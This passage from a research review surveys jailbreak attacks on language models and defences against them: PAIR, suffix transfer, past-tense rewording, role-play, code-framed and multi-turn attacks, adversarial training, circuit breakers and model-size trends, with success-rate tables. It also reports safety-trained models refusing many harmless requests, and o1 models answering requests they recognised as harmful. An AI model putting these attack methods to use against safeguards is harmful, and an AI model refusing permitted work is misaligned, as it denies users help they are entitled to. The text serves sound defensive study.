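*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which searches among readable prompts instead and often gives the request an invented reason or setting. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests to the open model Vicuna-13B, 73% to Gemini Pro, 51% to GPT-3.5 and 48% to GPT-4, but only 4% to Llama-2-7B-Chat and none to Claude 2.1. Its prompts are fluent English, much closer to the safety data than a nonsense suffix is, so the results show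 that learned refusals can miss a request even when it is written in ordinary language.

They also show large differences between models, which the attack alone cannot explain. Some of the differences come from measurement. For suffixes against Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chao and colleagues reported a success rate of 2%, Qi and colleagues 36.5%, and Zou and colleagues 84%. The teams used different requests and judges.

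### Whether suffixes transfer between models

The results of Zou and colleagues suggested that an attacker could find a suffix on a free model and use it against almost any other. If so, separately trained models would have the same weaknesses. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested this on 13 open models. They took three of the groups of models that had worked best for Zou and colleagues and found three suffixes on each group. They measured how much each suffix raised the attack success rate on 25 harmful requests, compared with no suffix. This comparison matters because some models answer many harmful requests without any attack.

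Six of the 13 models had received safety training with RLHF or DPO, and the average increase was close to zero for all six. The suffixes worked on some of the other models, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B. Two other automated attacks, one of which produces fluent text, transferred just as unevenly. Suffixes found on preference-trained models didn't transfer reliably either. Those from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa.

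The two studies conflict less than this suggests. When Meade and colleagues repeated the original experiment with the same settings, they got similar results on the four open models that both studies covered. They also found transfer to GPT-3.5, though little to GPT-4. They attribute their different conclusion to testing a wider range of models, and they claim only that this kind of search doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes. Zou and colleagues had suggested why GPT-3.5 might be a special case. Their search used Vicuna, whose training data included ChatGPT's answers, so it and GPT-3.5 may share weaknesses that other models lack.

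Meade and colleagues may have underestimated transfer in the newer study. They stopped each answer at 64 tokens, so harmful content after that point did not count. Several of their searches on preference-trained models also failed to find a suffix that worked even on the model it was developed on, and a suffix that fails there is a poor test of transfer.

Meade and colleagues also compared preference training with supervised fine-tuning. One supervised model, trained to copy the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models, but the suffix search jailbroke it within a few steps. The study's one controlled comparison suggests, however, that preference training does not itself supply resistance to suffixes. The researchers compared supervised and DPO versions of the same 1.3-billion-weight model, trained on the same data, and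 found them about equally vulnerable. They suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small for DPO to work well.

### The past-tense test

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a much milder change to requests than encoding them or adding nonsense strings, which are unusual enough that a failure on them may seem excusable. They had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people had done these things in the past, and allowed 20 attempts per request. As a control, they repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table gives attack success rates as judged by GPT-4.

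| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

The number of attempts explains only part of this, since a single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. Based on the control, the past tense itself seems to account for nearly all of the effect on Claude, while much of the effect on Gemma and R2D2 comes from any rewording of this kind combined with repeated attempts. R2D2's adversarial training against suffixes did little to protect it here. GPT-4o shows a similar pattern. Under a stricter judge, suffixes from Vicuna worked on it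 only 1% of the time, while the past tense worked 65% of the time.

With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the past-tense attack's success rate was lower for every model, falling from 53% to 25% for Claude. The judges' results differ partly because they depend on what counts as harmful. A question about history can have an innocent answer, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that o1-mini and o1-preview often replied with general information of little use to an attacker. The attack also worked less well on very specific requests.

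Mismatched generalisation fits these results better than the theorem of Wolf and colleagues. The theorem doesn't explain them because it describes a prompt that gradually accumulates evidence for a badly behaved source, and a past-tense question is one short, neutral sentence. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested mismatched generalisation by supplying the missing data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in varying numbers of ordinary conversations. They tested the model on the other 50 requests and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

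| Share of refusals in the added training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on requests the model had not seen, so the new refusals generalised across topics within the past tense. But the mixture that first brought the attack's success rate down to zero made the model refuse more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The 2% mixture looks like the better compromise. It left GPT-3.5 Turbo slightly harder to attack than Llama-3 8B, which refused 19% of the same harmless requests. The researchers expected more data to improve the trade-off further. They tested the repair only on the present and past tenses, so it is unknown whether it helped with other rewordings.

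### Whether safety has to match capability

Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model, which they call "safety-capability parity". A filter that can't decode a harmful request can't flag it, and human labellers face the same difficulty. The clearest support is that GPT-4 could follow encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't.

A more capable model isn't always easier to jailbreak, because better training can remove some weaknesses even as new abilities create others. One popular role-play jailbreak, which Wei and colleagues took from a public sharing site, worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3.

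The past-tense study challenges the idea that parity would be enough. All the models tested can understand the past tense, so the attack doesn't rely on an ability that the safety mechanism lacks. When attacks on o1-mini and o1-preview succeeded, the models often recognised in their reasoning summaries that the request might be harmful, but answered because the question was about history. The "purple" experiment is similar, since language models can easily recognise a single word. Parity may be necessary against encoded or otherwise obscure requests, but a model can understand a request well enough to refuse it and still answer.

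### Why the failures are hard to predict

Nobody can reliably predict, from the safety data and the wording of a new prompt, whether a refusal learned in training will carry over to that prompt. These failures are not random, however, since the past-tense attack works on GPT-4o repeatedly.

The number of words changed in a request is a poor predictor of whether a model will still refuse it. Translation replaces every word, yet Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two 2024 studies, by Dang and colleagues and by Li, Yong and Bach, in which preference training carried over from English to other languages. Changing the tense alters only a few words but often defeats the refusal. Transfer between languages also has exceptions, since harmful requests in languages with little training data are a known form of jailbreak.

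Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest, without testing it, that models represent the same idea similarly across languages but have to represent different tenses separately. If they are right, the distance between a new prompt's activations and those of the safety training data might predict failures better than the prompt's wording does. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* gives some support for this by showing that successful jailbreaks produce activations similar to those of safe inputs, but this finding came from attacks already known to work. The field has no accepted measure for predicting which new jailbreaks will succeed.

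Good scores on ordinary safety tests don't show that a model will resist jailbreaks. The model that copied Llama-2-7B-Chat did well on plain harmful requests, but suffix attacks broke it almost at once. The subject of a request matters too. The past-tense attack succeeded almost every time on hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think requests on the last three subjects contain more telltale words, which would mean the models had partly learned to refuse certain words.

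This uncertainty makes it hard for developers to know what a patch has achieved. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* warns that a patch can leave similar attacks open. A patch can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. But the model also refused a harmless request in the same role-play form, while other attacks together got it to answer all 32 harmful requests.

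## Training on attacks, and how far the protection carries

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks that worked against it, so that it resists them. Developers attack their own model, collect the harmful requests it answers, pair these with safe responses, retrain the model and attack it again. Each round supplies examples that the safety data lacked. Protecting the model against attacks that the developers didn't try is harder.

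### The training loop and its limits

A standard way to write the goal is

minimise over θ: E[ max over a in A of L(θ, a(x)) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a harmful request, A is the set of attacks used in training, and a(x) is the request disguised by one of these attacks. The loss L is large when the model is likely to answer harmfully. The maximum represents the search for the most damaging attack, and the minimum represents the training that follows. In practice the search finds a strong attack rather than the strongest one.

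Attacks outside A don't appear in this expression, so any protection against them depends on generalisation, as in ordinary safety training. Training adjusts the weights until the attacks in A stop working, so a low success rate for those attacks mainly shows that the training worked, and it overstates how well the model will resist others.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a Llama-2-7B model trained on ordinary instructions and public safety data, including jailbreaks from a collection called DAN. DAN jailbreaks succeeded against this model 27.3% of the time, compared with 66.0% for a version trained without the safety data. But on a new set of jailbreaks the success rate fell only from 71.0% to 67.7%, and on plain harmful requests it rose from 59.1% to 66.0%. Testing the model only on DAN would have made it look much safer than it was.

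A better way to test the protection is to leave whole types of attack out of the training data and then try them on the model. New prompts from a method used in training are likely to be worded like the training prompts, which makes them a weaker test.

### Training on attacked prompts

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench in early 2024, trains a model against adversarial suffixes. Their search method, GCG, needed about 20 minutes to find one suffix for a model with 7 billion weights, which was too slow to repeat from the beginning at every training step. They therefore kept a pool of 180 attacked requests. At each step they took a few from the pool, improved the suffixes against the current model, and then updated the model to minimise

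−log(1 − p(t | x′)) − log p(s | x′) + L₀

In this formula, x′ is the attacked request, t is the harmful opening the suffix aims for, and s is a fixed refusal. The first term discourages the harmful opening, since it is 2.3 when that opening has a probability of 0.9 and only 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. The second term encourages the refusal. L₀ is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which helps preserve the model's general ability.

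The researchers applied R2D2 to the base model Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench's ordinary requests. GCG is the only listed attack that R2D2 used in training.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 88.7% | 0.0% |
| None (plain request) | 84.9% | 1.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 82.9% | 5.3% |
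| AutoDAN (search starting from human-written jailbreaks) | 96.9% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | 69.2% | 57.2% |
| TAP (also rewrites requests with a language model) | 84.3% | 78.6% |

The protection extended well beyond suffixes, but hardly at all to the two attacks in which a language model rewrites the request. The comparison also makes R2D2 look better than it should, because Zephyr answered most plain harmful requests, so almost any refusal training would have improved it. When the requests came with background material, the R2D2 model still answered 50.6% of them without any attack. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, against 6.5 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need several different kinds of attack to generalise.

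*WildTeaming at Scale* pursued that idea with much more varied data. The researchers collected jailbreak tactics from real users' conversations with chatbots, then had language models combine several tactics in each new prompt. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 examples of four kinds: plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 50,000 examples of each kind, mixed with 300,000 general instructions, and also trained versions without some of the kinds.

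| Safety data used | Plain harmful requests answered | New WildJailbreak attacks answered | DAN attacks answered | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

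When the model was trained on all four kinds of data, attacks from the same source as the training data succeeded 1.7% of the time, while DAN attacks, which came from elsewhere, succeeded 14.0% of the time. The DAN figure may understate how often unfamiliar attacks succeed, since users whose conversations supplied the tactics may have borrowed from DAN. It is still a large improvement, and the model lost little general ability. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 75.9 to 74.6, and its MT-Bench score rose.

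Leaving out the harmless examples made the model refuse more than half of the harmless lookalikes, yet DAN attacks succeeded more often. A model trained only on disguised harmful requests can learn to refuse anything that resembles the disguises in its training data. Harmless lookalikes make that shortcut unreliable, so the model has to rely more on the request itself, which may be why the protection extended further when they were included.

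### Training the activations

Two other methods from 2024 try to avoid depending on particular prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) disturbs the model's activations while it processes a request. The method treats the model as two stages, f, which turns text into activations, and g, which turns activations into an answer. Training minimises

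E[ L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

where y is a safe response and δ is a disturbance, limited in size, which an optimiser chooses to bring out an undesirable answer. The model has to learn to respond safely despite the disturbance. Ordinary harmless data help it keep its other abilities.

This method is attractive because nobody has to find the words that would cause the disturbance. Every jailbreak has to act through the activations, so resistance to one disturbance could protect against many prompts that nobody has written yet. How many prompts it covers depends on the limit set on the disturbance's size. If the limit is too small, real jailbreaks can move the activations further than anything in training. If the limit is too large, the model has to resist disturbances that no prompt could cause, which might damage its ordinary abilities for no benefit. A jailbreak whose activations closely resemble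 those of a harmless request may also lie outside the limit.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes circuit breakers, which target harmful content as it forms inside the model. Training pushes the activations that accompany harmful answers away from their original direction, while keeping those for harmless text and refusals close to what they were. If a jailbreak gets a harmful answer started, the model can no longer continue it normally. Circuit breakers directly address shallow alignment because they don't rely on the first few tokens of an answer. The choice of training data still affects which harmful inputs trigger the change. The researchers found that leaving out the examples meant to preserve refusals made the model more robust but less capable.

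Xu and colleagues independently tested circuit breakers against 13 attacks on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, measuring the share of previously successful attempts that the defence stopped. Their figures average 77% for Llama and 71% for Mistral, but the results vary widely between attacks. On Llama, circuit breakers stopped 97% of the previously successful DrAttack attempts but only 29% of those from CodeAttacker, which presents a request as a programming task. On Mistral, they stopped 23% for DrAttack and 80% for CodeAttacker. ActorBreaker, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, still worked on Llama in about three quarters of the cases where it had succeeded before.

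Circuit breakers did better than R2D2 against attacks that rewrite requests, at least on Llama, where they stopped 76% of the PAIR attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On Mistral they stopped 47%, and PAIR still worked on about 42% of requests. Accuracy on mathematics and logic fell only slightly. Changing the activations seems to give broader protection than training on one type of attack, but a developer can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

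### The Egida study

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* is a larger test of how well protection carries over to new attack styles and topics. It also examines how little training data is enough. The researchers collected 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets, labelled them with 27 topics, and applied 20 attack styles. The resulting dataset, Egida, contains 61,830 prompts. They used 11 of the attack styles and six broad groups of topics for training, and kept the other nine styles and three groups for testing.

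They used four models that had already been through safety training, Llama-3.1-8B and 70B and Qwen-2.5-7B and 72B. They ran the training prompts through each model, collected its unsafe answers, and paired each one with a safe answer written by a different model. This produced between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model. They then used DPO to make the safe answers more likely.

Training on the full set lowered attack success rates on unseen topics and styles by 10 to 30 percentage points. After training, the most successful unseen style worked about 5% of the time, according to the paper. Three of the models got most of their improvement from the first 2,000 examples, while Qwen-2.5-7B improved steadily with more examples. The largest runs would have cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones at the cloud prices of the time.

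This is some of the best evidence that safety fine-tuning can generalise to new jailbreaks, but the test was not entirely independent of the training. One of the test styles came from ReNeLLM, a family of attacks that also supplied two of the training styles. The test attacks were also fixed templates, unlike PAIR, which adapts to the model's answers. The study therefore shows that protection can carry over from one set of templates to another.

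The results are somewhat uncertain because a classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the answers. The researchers checked it by labelling answers to 1,000 requests themselves. Excluding answers that people marked as uncertain, the classifier agreed with them 78% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. That level of agreement is reasonable for comparing models before and after training, but an exact figure such as a 5% success rate is less reliable because even a few misjudged answers could change it considerably.

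How often the models refused harmless requests depended on the model and the number of training examples. The researchers tested this with OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and counted refusals by keyword. Refusal rates stayed fairly stable for three of the models throughout the main experiment. For Llama-3.1-70B they rose sharply after 2,000 examples and passed 20% at about 4,000. The researchers then trained two models on much larger mixtures of 10,000 to 100,000 examples. At 50,000, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the prompts in the main OR-Bench set and 70% of those in its hard subset. Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate remained stable even at 100,000.

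General ability followed a similar pattern. In the main experiment, no model lost much on multiple-choice tests. On the test that required written answers, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell sharply, probably because it refused more often or changed its style. That test compares the wording of each answer with a reference, so a correct answer that is phrased differently can score badly. With 100,000 examples, Qwen-2.5-72B lost around 10% on the multiple-choice tests, while Llama-3.1-8B lost mainly on written answers.

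Two of the study's recommendations conflict with the 2024 work. The researchers found that the number of examples mattered more than the variety of attack styles, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had suggested that variety might be necessary. The results may differ because the Egida models had already received extensive safety training, while R2D2 started from a base model. The attack styles were also all templates, so adding another may have increased variety less than adding a completely different kind of attack would.

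They also advised against mixing safe data into the training, because every mixture they tried raised the attack success rate. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, by contrast, leaving out harmless examples made DAN attacks more successful. The safe data in the Egida experiment came from a general preference dataset, while WildJailbreak's harmless prompts imitated jailbreaks. General data may dilute the safety training, while harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks may teach the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

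### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Another approach is to train a model to reason about a safety policy before it answers. OpenAI's version, called deliberative alignment, teaches the model the policy and rewards it for applying the relevant rules in its reasoning. In principle this should generalise better than copying refusals, because a model that works out what a request is for may recognise the same purpose in an unfamiliar form.

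Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, looked for evidence that ordinary refusals don't involve such reasoning. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The classifiers could tell safe answers from unsafe ones with almost 100% accuracy at every layer. On reasoning questions, they could tell true answers from false ones only in the later layers, with accuracy not much more than 60%. The researchers then disabled the early parts of the network that were most useful for reasoning. Accuracy on the reasoning questions fell to about 50%, the level of chance, while accuracy on safety hardly changed.

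They conclude that refusals rest on surface signs of harm. The experiment shows that refusals can survive damage to reasoning, but safety was by far the easier of the two classification tasks, and performance on an easy task may survive many kinds of damage. The experiment also doesn't show that a model with better reasoning would refuse more jailbreaks. Phi-4-Reasoning, which was trained for general reasoning, did significantly worse than their models on safety tests, so the reasoning probably has to be about safety specifically.

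Their method begins by fine-tuning a model on answers that include step-by-step reasoning, for both harmful and ordinary requests. In about 15% of the remaining failures, the reasoning and the final answer didn't match, with safe reasoning before an unsafe answer or the reverse. To correct these cases, the researchers split the DPO loss in two:

L = w·L(reasoning) + (1 − w)·L(answer)

Another model scores how harmful each part of the preferred and rejected responses is. The weight w is the share of the total difference in harmfulness that comes from the reasoning, so training concentrates on the part that needs more correction. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the paper's tests, which cover 20 types of attack.

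| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with safety data | 26.0% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| Examples with safety data and reasoning | 7.6% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 9.1% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Alignment-Weighted DPO | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Adding reasoning to the examples helped every model, although ordinary DPO did almost as well as the new method on Llama-3.1-8B. Compared with training on safety examples without reasoning, the full method raised MMLU scores for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B but lowered them by 2.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B. A model trained this way also writes its reasoning before every answer, which takes extra time and computing power.

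The lowest success rates may overstate the protection. The researchers tested their own method, and some test attacks may have resembled the training data because the harmful prompts for DPO came from WildJailbreak. Encoded requests succeeded less than 5% of the time even against base models with no safety training, so they lower the average without showing any protection. The models also stayed safe when a prompt led them to skip the reasoning. This is useful in practice, but it suggests that the training strengthened refusals directly as well as teaching the models to reason.

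Independent tests by Xu and colleagues had more mixed results. Of the ten models they tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trained with deliberative alignment, resisted attacks best on average. Several attacks that worked on most older models almost never worked on it. But ReNeLLM succeeded against it 68.5% of the time and ActorBreaker 53%. The same attacks succeeded 27% and 25% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which the researchers list RLHF and guardrails but not deliberative alignment. The past-tense attack had also worked on most requests to o1-mini. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

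Because o1-mini had other safeguards too, these tests can't show how much of its robustness came from reasoning. On current evidence, training models to reason about safety seems to extend protection to more kinds of attack, but some attacks still succeed more than half the time.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most tests of a defence use attacks designed without that defence in mind. In an adaptive evaluation, the attackers know how the defence works and change their methods to defeat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks can bypass published defences against jailbreaks.

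Supporters of adversarial training can reply that an imperfect defence is still useful if it makes attacks take more effort. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, an attacker needs an average of 1/p attempts for each success. Reducing p from 50% to 2% raises that average from 2 to 50. Some people will give up, and a company that runs the model on its own servers has more chances to notice the repeated attempts and suspend the account.

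Attackers can choose their method, however, so a defence should be judged by the lowest value of c/p across all attacks. Xu and colleagues measured how much text each attack processed on Llama-3-8B. CodeAttacker used about 890 tokens per request, PAIR about 74,000, and the most token-intensive attack about 444,000. Dividing these figures by the attacks' success rates gives a rough estimate of the tokens needed per success. Circuit breakers raise that number from about 200,000 to 850,000 for PAIR, but only from about 1,500 to 2,200 for CodeAttacker. An attacker who switches to CodeAttacker therefore needs only about 700 more tokens per success than the most efficient attack needed before the defence.

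Making attacks harder to find also deters people less when they can share the results. Someone might spend hours finding a prompt that works and then post it online, where others can use it with almost no effort. If the model's weights are available to download, attackers can make as many attempts as they like on their own computers, where no company can see them or suspend their accounts.

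## Whether larger models resist jailbreaks better

Some studies have found that larger models are harder to jailbreak, some that size makes no difference, and some that larger models are often easier to jailbreak. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers compared and how they scored the results.

### Early results

The first large test suggested that larger models resist attacks better, at least after RLHF. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful answers from Anthropic's models in open-ended conversations. The models had 2.7 billion, 13 billion or 52 billion weights, and each size came in four versions. The first was given only an example conversation to imitate, and the second was given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The third generated 16 answers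 and kept the ones that a preference model, trained on human judgments of harm, scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF, using the same kind of preference model.

Ganguli and colleagues used a preference model to score every answer for harmlessness and recorded the worst score in each conversation. By this measure, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend. The version that filtered its own answers was the hardest to attack overall, though the researchers thought this was partly because its answers were evasive.

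There are two reasons to treat the RLHF result with caution. RLHF had trained those models to get high scores from a preference model, so their good scores partly reflect that training. The crowdworkers also rated their own success, and their ratings showed no clear trend with model size. However, those ratings were noisy. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement between raters was 0.32, where 1 is perfect.

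Two years later, Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within model families. Their HarmBench comparison covered six families, four attack methods and models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Robustness differed greatly between families, and the researchers concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

HarmBench's result on model size depends on what counts as a successful attack. For most requests, it counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do what the attacker asked, even if it does it badly, so malicious code that doesn't run still counts. This measures a model's willingness to help rather than its ability. Requests for copyrighted text are an exception, because the model has to reproduce the text itself. On those, attacks succeeded more often against the largest models, probably because the smaller ones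 couldn't produce the text. A judge that required correct answers to every request could therefore make larger models look less robust even if they were no more willing to help.

### Comparing the attacker with the target

Whether a jailbreak succeeds may depend less on the target's size than on how capable the target is compared with the attacker. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* with more than 600 attacker-target pairs of language models. They used four attacks that imitate human methods: PAIR, TAP, PAP (which relies on persuasion) and Crescendo (which spreads a request over several turns of conversation). Each attacker made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test.

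More capable attackers succeeded more often, and the increase was almost linear. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues took the highest success rate any attacker achieved with any attack, since one strong attacker is enough to cause a breach. This worst-case rate fell gradually as the target's MMLU-Pro score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, then fell quickly once the target scored higher. The fitted curve explained 83% of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83) after the researchers excluded four of the 29 targets.

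The four exceptions, the 7-billion, 13-billion and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B, were much harder to jailbreak than their test scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues point out that Llama 2 models are known for refusing too much, and that Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Leaving out the models that fit worst improves the fit of any curve, so the R² describes the other 25 targets and not language models in general. The exceptions also show that intensive safety training can affect jailbreak resistance more than general ability does.

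To predict the result for a particular pair, the researchers defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The logit stretches differences near the top of the scale, so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts about as much as one from 50% to 68%. They fitted a line for each target and then took the median across targets, without the early Llama models:

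logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When the attacker and target have equal scores, the predicted success rate is 31%. Model families differed here too, and an attacker needed a larger advantage against Llama 3 than against Qwen2.5 to succeed as often. The Qwen2.5 curve came close to the results for newer commercial reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which the researchers had not used to fit it.

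Those commercial models all scored higher than every attacker in the study, so the results don't show how they would do against an attacker with an equal score. The more capable targets may also have had more or better safety training. Panfilov and colleagues could not separate the effect of that training from the effect of general ability, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use for safety. A large model can still be easy to jailbreak, as Xu and colleagues found with Qwen3-235B.

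### Two large comparisons from 2026

Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei tested 32 open models from 13 families, ranging from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026). They found no general correlation between size and safety. Larger Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, but larger models were less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families and among the models DeepSeek distilled from R1. They conclude that larger models tend to be more vulnerable in most open families.

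Some of these trends rest on very few models. The Gemma trend comes from two data points, and the GPT-OSS trend comes from one model with 20 billion weights and one with 120 billion. Both GPT-OSS models were among the three safest in the study, so the smaller one's lead is weak evidence that size reduces safety.

The differences between families were much larger. GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3 were the safest, while Seed-OSS, the R1-distilled models and Mistral v0.3 were the most vulnerable. Seed-OSS-36B, released in August 2025, did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, which was about a year older and less than a quarter of its size.

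Distillation shows more clearly that training can change a model's safety without changing its size. DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning existing models on reasoning examples from the much larger R1. After DeepSeek did this to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one type of attack succeeded on 58.6% of AdvBench requests, up from 7.9%. The change may have little to do with reasoning itself, since fine-tuning on other kinds of harmless examples can also weaken refusals.

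In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) found that overall scores rose quickly with model size up to about 4 billion weights and slowly after that. They ran 121 models through 46 tests and compared different sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Qwen3.5 went from 59.0 out of 100 with 0.8 billion weights to 73.4 with 4 billion, and gained only about 3 more points by 27 billion. The researchers suggest that a model needs a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour, after which the choice of training matters more.

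This overall score is a poor measure of jailbreak resistance because it averages nine areas, including factual accuracy, code security, privacy and fairness. A small model could raise its score just by learning more facts. The separate scores for resisting jailbreaks vary far more between model families than between sizes, as this selection shows.

| Model | Jailbreak score (higher is safer) |
|---|---|
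| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 99.2 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 72.7 |
| Gemma4-31B | 73.6 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 47.8 |

The Qwen models score so close to 100 that these tests could hardly detect any further benefit from size. A harder set of attacks might reveal differences between them.

Deniz and colleagues also found damage from R1 distillation. In their most extreme case, a score called adversarial robustness fell from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. This score comes from ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, after small changes to the wording. It does not measure resistance to jailbreaks. The result supports the view that training method can matter more than size, but it isn't direct evidence about refusals.

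### Why the results differ

The number of weights is only a rough guide to a model's ability. Better data and training let newer small models outscore older ones that are several times larger. Some models also use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion per token, so a researcher could plot it at either size. Robustness to jailbreaks could therefore rise with ability across the field without rising with the number of weights.

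This can't explain all of the disagreement. Within a family and generation, the larger model is usually more capable, so the capability-gap results suggest it should be harder to jailbreak. Li and colleagues found the opposite in several families.

Differences between the attacks may explain part of the conflict. Panfilov and colleagues used an attacking model that had to phrase its request convincingly, and a more capable target may be harder to fool. Li and colleagues also included attacks that supply the opening of the model's response, much like the prefilling attacks on shallow alignment. These attacks don't depend on fooling the target, so there is less reason to expect a more capable model to resist them better. Results can differ even within one model family. Li and colleagues found that Qwen models became less safe with size, while Panfilov and colleagues cite preliminary evidence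 from Howe and colleagues (2025) that adversarial suffixes worked less well on larger Qwen2.5 models.

Average and worst-case scores can also rank two models differently. Suppose each of ten attacks succeeds 20% of the time against a small model. Against a large model, nine of them succeed 5% of the time and the tenth succeeds 80% of the time. The large model is safer on average, with an attack success rate of 12.5% compared with 20%, but much less safe against an attacker who knows which attack to use. Li and colleagues combined the two approaches by taking the most successful of several attack settings on each of five datasets and then averaging across the datasets.

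The comparison also depends on how the researchers treated reasoning. They counted a response as unsafe if either the final answer or the reasoning before it contained harmful content. On one dataset, with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe responses 21.9% of the time and Qwen3-8B 15.6%. With reasoning switched off, the rates were 7.0% and 8.8%, so the larger model was slightly safer. When the researchers judged only the final answers with reasoning on, the rates were 13.3% and 11.5%, so most of the larger model's apparent disadvantage came from responses in which only the reasoning was harmful.

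Differences in safety training are the hardest to correct for. Developers use different data, methods and amounts of computing power, and publish few details. Even models that share a family name may have been trained differently. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, came out after the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. A trend line through all three would mix the effect of size with that of Meta's later training decisions.

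### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

Ganguli and colleagues came closest to isolating size, because one company trained all of their models in similar ways. But they increased the size of the preference model along with the language model, so the improvement after RLHF could have come from either or both. The models that filtered their own answers also had larger preference models at larger sizes but showed no trend with size, which is weak evidence that the preference model doesn't fully explain the improvement.

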